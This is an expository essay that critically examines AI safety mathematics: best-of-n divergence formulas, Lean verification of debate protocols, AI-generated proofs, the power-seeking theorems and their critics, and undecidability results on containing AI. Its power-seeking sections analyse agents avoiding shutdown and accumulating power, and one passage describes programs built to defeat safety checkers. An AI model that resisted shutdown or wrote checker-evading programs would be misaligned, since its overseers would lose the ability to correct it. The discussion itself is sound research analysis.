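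The error grows with n. With four draws, the two-output model prints 0 only if all four come up 0, which has probability 1/16. The true divergence is

$$\frac{15}{16}\log\frac{15/16}{1/2}+\frac{1}{16}\log\frac{1/16}{1/2}\approx 0.46\text{ nats},$$

whereas the formula gives 0.64. With 64 draws the model practically always prints 1. The true value is then about 0.69, and the formula gives 3.17, more than four times as much.

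The hidden condition is that n draws are very unlikely to contain the same answer twice. Beirami and colleagues note that Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao left this condition implicit in an earlier derivation, from 2022. The condition usually holds for long text answers when n is moderate, but not for answers to yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions.

The formula can also fail in safety work. Suppose a model responds to a dangerous request with the same one-line refusal 10% of the time, and the reward model scores that refusal above everything else. As n grows, the selected answer is almost always the refusal, and the true divergence approaches log 10, or about 2.3 nats. At n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.9 nats, and its value keeps rising with n. Anyone who used it to compare best-of-n with another method would greatly overestimate how much best-of-n had changed the model. Fits that use the formula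 as their horizontal axis depend on the same condition.

Six papers used this formula, but using a formula does not verify it. Checking the case of a fair coin and n = 2 would have been enough to refute it. When a paper claims an exact equality, the quickest test is usually to work out the smallest case by hand.

Beirami and colleagues are more careful about their own results. They state that they assume a finite number of possible answers and no ties in reward. They prove that their new estimator always lies between zero and the old formula, and they present their claim about its average separately, as a conjecture. A reader who needs a guaranteed ceiling on how far a policy has moved can get one from the old formula, though it is often loose. The new estimator is probably closer to the true value, but it isn't guaranteed to be a ceiling.

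### What a proof assistant verifies

Referees and readers can miss errors in a long proof. Proof assistants, such as the widely used Lean, are software that checks each step mechanically. In Lean, an author writes the definitions, statement and proof as code. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from its logical rules and a few basic axioms, unless the author has added other axioms or used the keyword "sorry" to leave a step unproved. Both are easy to look for, and if the code contains neither, an error in the formal proof is extremely unlikely.

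Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone defines an "aligned agent" by two requirements that contradict each other. No agent meets both, so Lean will accept a proof that every aligned agent is harmless and also a proof that every aligned agent is harmful. Conventions can cause smaller mismatches. In Lean's standard mathematical library, a number divided by zero is zero, so a formal statement about 1/x also covers x = 0, which the written statement excludes.

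Lean would never have accepted a proof that the best-of-n formula is an equality for models with a finite set of answers, because the equality is false for those models. It would have accepted the calculation about ranks, which is correct, but the reader would still have had to notice that the calculation is about ranks rather than answers.

*Formal Conjectures*, a library of open conjectures written in Lean, encourages contributors to report and fix incorrect formalisations. Because nobody has proved these conjectures yet, a wrong statement can go unnoticed until someone reads it closely or proves it suspiciously easily.

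### A formal proof about AI debate

A good example from alignment research is debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems argue over a claim, and a human judge decides which is right. The original analysis, by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei in 2018, assumed debaters with unlimited computing power and covered only arguments without randomness. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols that limit the debaters' computing power as well as the judge's and allow randomness. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* contains a Lean proof that that paper's main protocol for random computations works.

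In the protocol, two players called Alice and Bob debate the result of a long random computation, one bit at a time. The computation can query an "oracle", which stands for human judgement. At each step Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1. If Bob accepts her figure, the protocol draws the bit with that probability and moves on. If he rejects it, a verifier called Vera examines that one step and her ruling ends the debate, so she rules at most once however long the computation is.

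Under the theorem, if the claim is true, an honest Alice is likely to win whatever Bob does, and if it is false, an honest Bob is likely to win whatever Alice does. The theorem requires the computation to be stable, meaning that a small change in the oracle's answers can change the probability of the final result only slightly (a Lipschitz condition).

The formal theorem differs slightly from the one in the paper, and the documentation lists the differences. The Lean version proves that the protocol gives the right answer but leaves out the paper's claims about memory, so it can't be cited in support of them. Its measure of running time counts only oracle queries. It also assumes a weaker form of the Lipschitz condition, which makes the theorem slightly stronger than the original.

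A reader who trusts Lean still has to read the definitions, but these are much shorter than the proof. Irving (2023) posted the main ones to a forum for Lean users in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*. His definition of a probability distribution requires a finite number of possible outcomes, no negative probabilities and a total of 1. Anyone with some school mathematics can confirm that this is reasonable. The definition of a computation takes more thought. It allows the computation to get information about the oracle only through queries, because otherwise the number of queries would not measure the work involved. Irving described the result as "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper behind it as a "baby step", and thanked another Lean user, Eric Wieser, for a careful review.

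None of this shows that debate would work with real AI systems. *How to Avoid Debate*, a later paper on supervising a single AI system, points out that debate assumes two equally capable models, one of which tells the truth, and that this may be unrealistic. In the Lean code, the honest players are part of the setup. The claim that a trained model would play like one of them is a linking assumption, which no proof assistant can check.

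### AI-written proofs

AI systems can now write proofs much faster than people can read them, so it matters more who or what has checked each one. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026), OpenAI announced a release of results from an unreleased model. Retraction Watch reported that the release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The mathematics is not about alignment, but the proofs had been verified to very different degrees, so the release is a useful test of the checks described here.

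Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release came with Lean proofs. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledged that some of the results without Lean proofs might be flawed. One day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean would not have accepted a proof containing that error, but none of the three had a Lean proof, as the blogger thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

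Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Lean can catch a bad proof, but it can't check whether a theorem matches the open problem it was supposed to solve or whether somebody else proved it years ago.

The results with Lean proofs therefore still needed someone to check that the formal statements matched the original problems. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed this. Until a specialist has compared the two, a fair label for such a result is "theorem as stated in the code; match with the original problem unconfirmed". For results without Lean proofs, "claimed theorem; no independent check" is about right. A result with this second label may well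 be correct. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about the majority without Lean proofs.

OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians based at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to publish the results. According to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026), this was not an endorsement of the proofs, so the group shouldn't be counted as referees either. The group recommends formal proofs wherever possible and asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on private models that other researchers can't use.

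### When the code and the paper contain different proofs

A written proof can be wrong even when the formal statement beside it is right and Lean accepts the formal proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They asked a chatbot to turn a written proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1 into Lean code. The written proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation.

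Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much more important case. In September 2026 OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof that it presented as a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a certain function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the code uses m + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different infinite series. When they asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, to compare the lemma with the code, it found the same discrepancy in under four minutes. In another place, the paper and the code give different bounds and different arguments for them.

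Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution and the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal, while OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports. If so, the headline theorem is well supported, but the individual lemmas may not be. A mathematician who wants to use the m + 4 bound in new work has only the written proof, and has to check it in the ordinary way.

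The same paper argues that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. This means no software can guarantee a faithful translation of every possible text, but a specialist can still compare one paper with one piece of code.

All of these checks require access to the text. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous open problem, in a proof of 1,147 pages. It did not publish the proof, but left a committee of five physicists to decide what to do with it. They said they wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. Until it is released, readers outside the committee cannot check it, even if the committee concludes that it is correct.

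## Checking whether a theorem's assumptions hold for real AI systems

A correctly proved theorem can still fail to support the conclusion people draw from it. Suppose a company screens requests to a chatbot with two monitors, each of which misses 1% of dangerous requests. If their misses are independent, then by a theorem of probability, both monitors will miss only one dangerous request in 10,000. But if the monitors are copies of one model, they will miss the same requests, so the theorem doesn't apply and the true rate will be one in 100.

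The following steps show how much of a conclusion a theorem supports.

1. List the assumptions, including those inside the definitions.
2. Match each assumption to a property of the real system.
3. Mark each match as measured, argued or merely assumed, and note any that are known to fail.
4. State the conclusion that survives.

The company can measure how well the assumption holds for its two monitors by running both on the same dangerous requests and counting how many both miss. Checking an assumption is rarely this easy in alignment. The power-seeking theorems are a good case to practise on, because their best-known critic accepts the proofs but disputes almost everything people infer from them.

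### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Many writers on AI risk expect advanced AI systems to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. This idea, called instrumental convergence, is a premise in longer arguments, such as Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Turner, Smith and colleagues gave it a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, published at a conference in 2021).

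The setting is a finite Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to every state. The agent collects the reward of each state it visits, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of later rewards. An optimal policy collects the largest possible discounted total.

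Power, in this paper, is the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s,

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here V* is the largest total discounted reward an agent can collect starting from s under the reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. The expectation averages over many possible reward functions.

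This number depends on which reward functions one averages over. If all of them reward only shutdown, shutdown is the most powerful state. To avoid relying on any single choice, Turner and colleagues take a reward function, consider every way of reassigning its values to different states, and count how many of these reassignments favour each option.

### One shutdown state and three outcomes

Suppose a robot can either switch itself off or walk into a corridor that leads to three rooms, A, B and C. It can't leave a room after entering it or switch itself back on. The robot is judged by its average reward over an endless future, so only its final state matters.

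Suppose each state's reward is a random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A robot that is off receives the reward for being off, which averages 1/2. A robot in the corridor can go to the best of three rooms, and the largest of three such rewards averages 3/4. The corridor therefore has more power than the off state.

There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the four final states. In six of these relabellings, "off" gets the 4, so the robot should switch itself off. In the other 18, a room gets the 4, so the robot should stay on.

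The proof uses a symmetry. If an assignment of rewards makes "off" the single best state, swapping the rewards of "off" and room A makes room A the single best state. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so each assignment that favors "off" is matched with its own assignment that favors staying on. Assignments that favor "off" therefore can't be the majority. This argument works for any set of rewards, and requires only that the options on one side contain a copy of the options on the other. Rooms B and C allow two more swaps, so the ratio here is three to one.

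The theorem guarantees only that at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour staying on as favour switching off, which is weaker than "most goals favour survival". If the rewards are instead 1, 1, 1 and 0, there are four arrangements. When "off" gets the 0, the robot must stay on. In the other three, "off" is as good as the best room, so the robot has no reason to avoid it. The theorem still holds because no arrangement favours switching off, but only one in four favours staying on. A robot that is easily satisfied may therefore have no objection to being switched off.

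Optimal agents also don't always move towards power. In a small environment in the appendix, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. With random rewards, the action leading to the less powerful state is optimal two-thirds of the time, because the more powerful state is a detour for most goals.

Turner and colleagues applied their result on shutdown to the video game Pac-Man. A player who dies reaches a single "game over" state, while one who survives can still reach thousands of others, so they concluded that most reward functions favour staying alive, including those unrelated to the game's score. They also conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they warn that their results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power."

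### Assumptions inside the model

The warning is about two assumptions that usually fail. Real agents see only part of their surroundings, and trained policies are rarely optimal. Optimality matters even for the definition of power, as an example in the appendix shows. An optimal agent would buy the winning lottery ticket, because some policy does, but we wouldn't say that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues suggest measuring power by the best policy an agent actually knows, which can reverse the ranking of two states by power.

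The swap also requires the options on both sides to match exactly, including their probabilities, and this condition is easier to miss. Suppose one of the ghosts in Pac-Man moves at random. Dying now leads to one particular "game over" screen with certainty, but a player who survives can't be certain of reaching any particular screen, because the ghost could be anywhere when the game ends. No swap can turn a certain outcome into several possible ones, so the theorem doesn't apply. Staying alive may still be the better choice for most reward functions, but that would need a different proof. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their condition hard to meet.

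The theorem gives a count of relabellings, which can be read as a probability only if each relabelling is equally likely. Turner and colleagues note in a footnote that some may be more likely than others in practice, and later point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

### Thorstad's five challenges

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) began by saying that the argument for catastrophe must show that agents will pursue so much power that humanity permanently loses control. Showing that power would help with many goals, or even that many agents will pursue some power, isn't enough. Thorstad would find money useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

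He raises five challenges:

- Premise shifting: the theorems prove something other than the claim the argument needs.
- The wise fool problem: the models describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to weigh the reasons against it.
- Designer neutrality: the models assume almost nothing about what designers will do.
- Threat durability: a threat with an easy fix is not much of a threat.
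- Amorality: the models leave out moral understanding and motivation.

Premise shifting is a serious problem for the conjecture about resources, though it doesn't affect the theorem. An agent with a great deal of power in the paper's sense is well placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are. If its goal is to save whales, more power helps it save more of them. Thorstad notes that an agent that regards shutdown as best could even shut itself down without contradicting any of the theorems. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why power-seeking takes power away from others.

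The wise fool problem is about whether the model matches the real system. The model assigns rewards directly to states, and those rewards are the agent's only reasons for or against shutdown. Thorstad argues that this is too crude for an agent with sophisticated reasoning. He may be right, but crudeness alone doesn't show that the prediction is wrong, so a critic also has to say which missing feature would change the prediction.

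Thorstad's amorality objection imagines an agent that can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most relabellings of the correct moral values tell against helping, yet nobody would infer that a reasonably decent person is likely to harm her. The objection applies to the wider argument rather than the theorem, which makes no claim about how agents come to have their values. The designer neutrality objection also applies to the wider argument. Counting relabellings is irrelevant to what a single agent will do, because an agent maximises its own rewards and ignores their relabellings. If the count is meant to cover agents that designers might have built, the argument needs evidence that they could easily have built the others.

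Thorstad makes a similar point about an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. Their agent gives each region of a universe a weight, and takes resources from regions with low weights to improve those with high ones. People live in one of the regions. The weights are an input, so if the human region has the highest weight, the same theorems imply that the agent moves resources towards people. Thorstad says that designers could simply make that weight large. They could do so in the model, but whether developers can give a trained system a chosen value is one of the main open questions in alignment. His fix is therefore as much an assumption as the low weight on the human region was.

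### Dreamland

The challenge about durability is the most closely tied to the theorem, because it applies the theorem to a modified example. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network in which every state leads directly to every other and none leads out. Its states stand for harmless internal processes such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem now favours entering Dreamland.

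In the robot example, suppose we replace "off" with nine dream states, together called Dreamland, and the robot can stay in any of them forever. With the three rooms, that makes 12 final states. If all 12 rewards differ, the highest belongs to a dream state in nine of every 12 relabellings. This reverses the earlier count, which was three to one for staying on.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If we accept the prediction, designers can remove the threat by giving agents a Dreamland. We could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see the dream states as much the same and value them alike, so the nine states count as one and the theorem again predicts a preference for the rooms. But that reply depends on what agents care about, and the theorem was supposed to work without that knowledge. If the modeller can choose how many states shutdown contains, the fact that it was first modelled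 as a single state shows little.

The theorem gives the correct count in both environments, so I would not call Dreamland a counterexample. Dreamland shows that the count depends on which final states an agent treats as different. One can still defend the original prediction by arguing that real goals are mostly about things in the outside world, which a switched-off machine can't affect. That is plausible for a system built to run a factory or win a market, but it needs evidence about how trained systems represent their goals.

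### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli's 2022 sequel drops several of the assumptions, including optimal policies, full observation and a finite number of options. The remaining assumption is a property they call retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to another.

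A robot that often errs might pick each final state with a probability proportional to e³ʳ, where r is the state's reward. One of its four possible final states has reward 1 and the others have 0. If "off" has the reward of 1, the robot switches itself off about 87% of the time. If a room has it, the robot switches itself off only about 4% of the time. Staying on is more likely than switching off in three of the four arrangements, as it was for an optimal robot. The same argument, which swaps the rewards of two states, also works for agents that settle for any good enough outcome, and even for agents that minimise their utility. It fails for a machine that always turns itself off after an hour, because no setting can change that.

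This resolves part of the wise fool problem, since the result no longer depends on perfect optimisation. It does not address Dreamland or designer neutrality, because the result still relies on counting settings. The link to trained systems also remains a guess. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, Turner and Tadepalli write "Here is some speculation" before suggesting that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an agent.

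Turner later criticised his own first paper more sharply, writing that it strongly makes the mistake of treating reward as what the agent pursues, and that the sequel does so less. In training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so the trained system need not have reward as its goal or behave as the best reward-collector would. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent trained to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. A theorem about optimal policies for the chest reward would have predicted the wrong behaviour. Turner still likes the mathematics of both papers, but he now regards optimal policies as a misleading way to think about alignment.

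### Replies since 2024

Thorstad's 2026 paper reduces the five challenges to three. It keeps premise shifting and threat durability, and adds one about what relabellings can show. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, so it shuts itself down. Most swaps of the 3 with another state's value would make it avoid shutdown. Thorstad argues that we can learn nothing from this about how the agent behaves, and little about how easily it could have turned out otherwise. Its values came from learning in a particular environment, and learning doesn't shuffle values at random.

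Thorstad is right that the count gives no probability by itself, but his positive case is weaker. He asked GPT-4o whether, given the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up research. The answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. An answer to a hypothetical question is poor evidence about what a system does while pursuing a real task. It shows moral understanding, which Thorstad's own 2024 paper separates from moral motivation.

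The philosopher Dmitri Gallow asked what follows if one knows almost nothing about an agent's desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow found only tendencies towards preserving options, preserving current goals and leaving less to chance. Gallow doesn't think these amount to seeking power over people. Disempowering humanity might even reduce an agent's options by leaving fewer agents to interact with, and an agent can be biased towards keeping its options open without being biased towards having as many as possible.

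*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid Gallow's objection by not using a distribution over goals. Instead, it derives the direction of an agent's incentive regarding human override from premises about persistence. But in the paper's words, "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". This is a major limitation, because a slight incentive to avoid override may never outweigh an agent's other reasons.

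The most thorough reply is Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He drops Markov decision processes and considers any agent that maximises expected utility over final outcomes. A choice gives the agent more power if it opens up a larger set of lotteries. He assumes the agent's goals are random, meaning that no outcome is favoured in advance, no utility function is ruled out and the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

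A random agent is more likely than not to choose an option that offers every lottery the other option does and some more. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses the option with the larger set with probability 1. Gallow objected that some definitions make it a tautology that power is valuable. Tarsney accepts that his proofs are elementary, but points out that they also show when an agent would take a risk or give something up to gain power.

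Tarsney also proves an equally important negative result, that no ranking of all possible choices by power can predict the behavior of random agents in every case. Most real choices involve trade-offs, so neither choice's set of lotteries contains the other's, and which choice gives more power depends on the agent. Suppose there are four outcomes. One choice lets the agent eliminate any outcome and leaves a 1/3 chance of each of the rest. The other lets it raise any outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is content with the rest gets an expected utility of 1 from the first choice and 5/6 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second.

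Instrumental convergence makes a stronger prediction about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost surely, because that ability helps with nearly any goal. It may predict very little in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is dangerous and takes a lot of resources. Power also doesn't always come at other people's expense. For example, if friends ordering pizza would each go along with anyone's suggestion, they all have absolute power over the toppings.

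Tarsney assumes expected utility maximisation, which the coherence theorems don't establish for agents in general, and he is himself sceptical of the coherence arguments. He also doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random. But he notes that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. He and Thorstad differ on this point. Predicting catastrophe requires a strong claim about what agents will do, but a serious possibility that developers can't rule out is enough to matter when they decide whether to deploy an agent. A default tendency to seek power would make that possibility harder to rule out.

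Experiments have so far addressed a different question. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) studies checkpoints, or saved stages of training, of the language model OLMo-3. RLVR is reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct. The paper tests the checkpoints on six kinds of task based on the classic convergent drives. A second model scores each response from 0 to 1, and the paper measures the share of responses that score above 0.5. It says the philosophical critiques "do not dissolve the safety concern, but they change the empirical burden".

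This test uses one model to judge whether another model's text contains power-seeking reasoning. It doesn't test the theorem's count, which is about what happens as the reward varies. A closer test would train many copies of one model on relabelled rewards, give each copy a chance to avoid shutdown, and count how many take it. Even that wouldn't show how often developers choose each kind of reward.

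### The matched assumptions

The table applies the matching steps to the claim that advanced AI systems will, by default, take power from people. The last two rows list assumptions that the claim requires but the theorem doesn't.

| Assumption | Match with real AI systems | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sees the full state of a finite environment | Real agents see only part of their surroundings | Fails; the 2022 sequel doesn't need it |
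| The policy is optimal for the reward | Trained policies are rarely optimal, and may pursue something other than reward | Fails; retargetability replaces it, and that match is argued |
| The options after shutdown match a part of the options elsewhere | Depends on which outcomes the agent treats as different, and on randomness | Argued; Dreamland reverses the result |
| Every relabelling is about equally likely | Developers choose rewards on purpose, with imperfect control over the result | Merely assumed |
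| Keeping options open means taking power from people | Depends on the agent's goals and on who else is competing | Conjectured |

No row has the status "measured", so the conclusion remains conditional. If the options after shutdown match a part of the options elsewhere, at least as many settings of a retargetable agent favour staying on as favour shutting down. This is a reason to test for shutdown avoidance before deployment, but it does not give the probability that a particular system will resist shutdown, let alone disempower anyone.

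### What idealised models are for

Theorists who work with such models often claim less for them than their readers do. *Modeling versus Implementation* discusses AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that plans to maximise its future reward. Analysis of AIXI suggests that it would seize control of its own reward mechanism. Nobody can build AIXI, but the mathematics makes the assumptions behind that result clear. One is that the agent plans for reward, whereas an ordinary system trained by reinforcement learning carries out the behaviour it has learned. Turner thought his first paper had blurred this same distinction.

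*Modeling versus Implementation* largely accepts using abstract models to predict why an alignment plan will fail. Concluding that a plan will work is harder, because the model must then hold up under vast increases in intelligence, and a powerful optimiser may exploit any gap between the model and the world. A commenter on the essay suggests judging such work by how closely the object in the theorem resembles the actual code, how much evidence there is for the formal statement, and how well justified the assumptions are. The power-seeking theorems do very well on evidence, since they have proofs, but poorly on resemblance to actual code.

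Tarsney defends idealisation by comparison with Good's theorem in decision theory, which shows that free information never has negative expected value for an agent that maximises expected utility. Getting information almost always takes time, money or effort, but the theorem still explains why agents would want it, and what it takes to get it can be considered separately. The power-seeking theorems isolate a mechanism in the same way. Shutdown prevents some outcomes, so an agent whose goal is one of them has a reason to avoid shutdown. Experiments are needed to find out how often trained systems have such goals and how strongly they pursue them.

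## Reading proofs that AI safety is impossible or guaranteed

Unlike the power-seeking theorems, which count reward functions, other theorems lead to absolute claims, for example that no program can tell whether an AI system is safe, or that a certain system will never cause harm. Whether such a theorem applies to a real system often depends on the words "all", "some" and "always". "For every lock, some burglar can open it" is a much weaker claim than "some burglar can open every lock", but it is easy to turn one into the other when summarizing carelessly.

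### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide a non-trivial behavioural property for every program. A behavioural property depends only on what a program does, and a non-trivial one holds for some programs but not others. To decide such a property, a checker must always finish and give the right answer. "Never performs a forbidden action" is such a property.

The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a program D could tell whether any given program will ever stop. Someone could then write a program that runs D on its own code and does the opposite of what D predicts. D would be wrong about that program, so D can't exist.

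For any program P, we can build a new program that runs P with its outputs hidden, then performs the forbidden action if P stops. The new program is safe if and only if P never stops. A perfect safety checker could therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The same proof works for other behavioural properties, with a different step after P stops.

So for every checker, there is some program on which it fails. The theorem doesn't identify a program whose safety nobody could ever establish, and it doesn't show that any particular AI system is a hard case. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example of a hard case, a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and "opens the safe" if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody has proved the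 conjecture, but a proof would show that the program is safe.

### What a checker can still do

Rice's theorem allows a checker that answers "safe" only when it has a proof and "unknown" otherwise. The simplest one searches a program's code for the forbidden instruction. It answers "safe" if the instruction is absent and the program has no other way to perform the action. It answers "unknown" for harmless programs that contain the instruction but never reach it. The eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run in an operating system's core, also admits only programs that it can prove safe.

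Experiments can measure how often such a checker has to answer "unknown". Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a simple language. Cautious checkers certified 98.2% of them for safety and were never wrong. He also drew 2.2 million longer programs at random, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the programs whose status he could establish, running each for 128 steps exposed every violation.

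However, programs can be written to defeat the checker. For any checker that never wrongly answers "safe", Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program, about as long as the checker, that the checker cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The checker can never issue that certificate, so the program never performs the action. An AI system could write such programs on purpose. A gatekeeper that blocks everything marked "unknown" would stop them, but it would also block some harmless programs.

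A time limit makes the question decidable, since one can run the program in isolation until the time is up. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must take about as long as the limit itself on some programs. He also proves that some requirements are harder to check than a ban on one action. Watching a program long enough will expose any forbidden action it takes, but no method can confirm every case where a program answers all requests, or every case where one fails to.

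His paper is a preprint, and it uses "safe" to mean only that a program never performs one specified operation. He states that this is not a model of harm, and he doesn't claim that deployed agents fail. His practical advice does follow from the theorems. He advises people writing rules who want checkable evidence to require something a finite record can confirm, such as a signed statement before the program acts.

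### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from the same mathematics in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021). They prove that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether running that program on that input will harm humans. The proof is the construction above, with an instruction called HarmHumans() as the forbidden action.

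Roman Yampolskiy, who considers powerful AI uncontainable, noted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that Alfonseca and colleagues prove this "only for arbitrary programs". They try to close that gap by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program it receives as input. Then, even for this one system, no checker can sort all possible inputs into harmful and harmless. But an ordinary laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people use phones every day without any such guarantee and have good practical reasons for confidence. They reasonably doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, but they concede that computability theory cannot answer the question.

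The theorem's definition of containment is also demanding. A control strategy must block the system when there is reason to predict harm and let it act when there isn't. A strategy that blocks whatever it can't prove safe fails the second requirement because it also blocks some safe actions, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

They consider restricting the system to programs that people can verify, but reject this because a superintelligence would use a general programming language and take the state of the world as its input, and because problems such as epidemics and poverty are too hard for restricted systems. No theorem supports this judgement about usefulness. A general language also doesn't prevent verification, since people can write a ten-line program in one and prove it correct.

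Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept the undecidability result but draw the opposite lesson in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Scientific Reports*. They propose starting from components with a proven property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. For example, if two components always finish, running one after the other always finishes too. This method yields infinitely many verified systems, but it leaves out many others that are also safe.

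A standard neural network performs a fixed number of operations, so it always halts. If its input has L bits, one could in principle test all 2ᴸ inputs. For a message of 40 characters at 8 bits each, that is about 10⁹⁶ tests, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. A "judge" program examines each output, and the system replaces any that the judge rejects with a default that the judge accepts. If the network and the judge both always halt, the system never releases an output that the judge rejects.

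This guarantee is correct, but it assumes that a judge that captures what people want already exists. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this and do not address how to build one. If the judge is a trained classifier, the system will still release any harmful output that the classifier wrongly accepts.

The claim in their title also requires a limit on the size of the input. They write that ensuring a system halts makes its other properties decidable, which is true with such a limit, as in their neural-network example, but not without one. Consider a program that, on input n, runs another program P for n steps and prints something harmful if P has stopped by then. It halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever prints anything harmful requires deciding whether P halts, which is impossible in general. An agent that works in a loop can keep taking in new data, so it also needs a limit on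 the number of steps, which they recommend.

They also suggest a reward that falls over time, so that the system eventually prefers to stop. That works for an agent that maximises this reward, but a trained system may not have reward as its goal, as Turner pointed out about his own theorems.

The two papers agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether a system restricted enough to verify could still do the work people want from a superintelligence. Only building such systems would settle that question.

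### *The Alignment Trap*

In *The Alignment Trap*, a preprint that lists no journal or conference, Yao (2025) claims five independent mathematical proofs that aligning AI through machine learning is impossible. The paper uses several definitions of "safe". A policy may be safe if it never gives a harmful output, if its rate of harmful outputs is below some ε, or if its outputs stay safe when the input changes slightly.

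One theorem shows that checking whether a policy is perfectly safe is "coNP-complete", which means that a fast method that worked for every policy would also give fast methods for a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. The proof takes any logical formula and builds a policy that acts safely on the inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on the rest. The policy is perfectly safe exactly if the formula is true for every input, so checking the policy is at least as hard as checking the formula. The result is sound and of a familiar kind, but it is about policies in general. Yao concludes that verifying complex AI systems would take longer than the lifetime of the universe, which the theorem doesn't show for any particular system.

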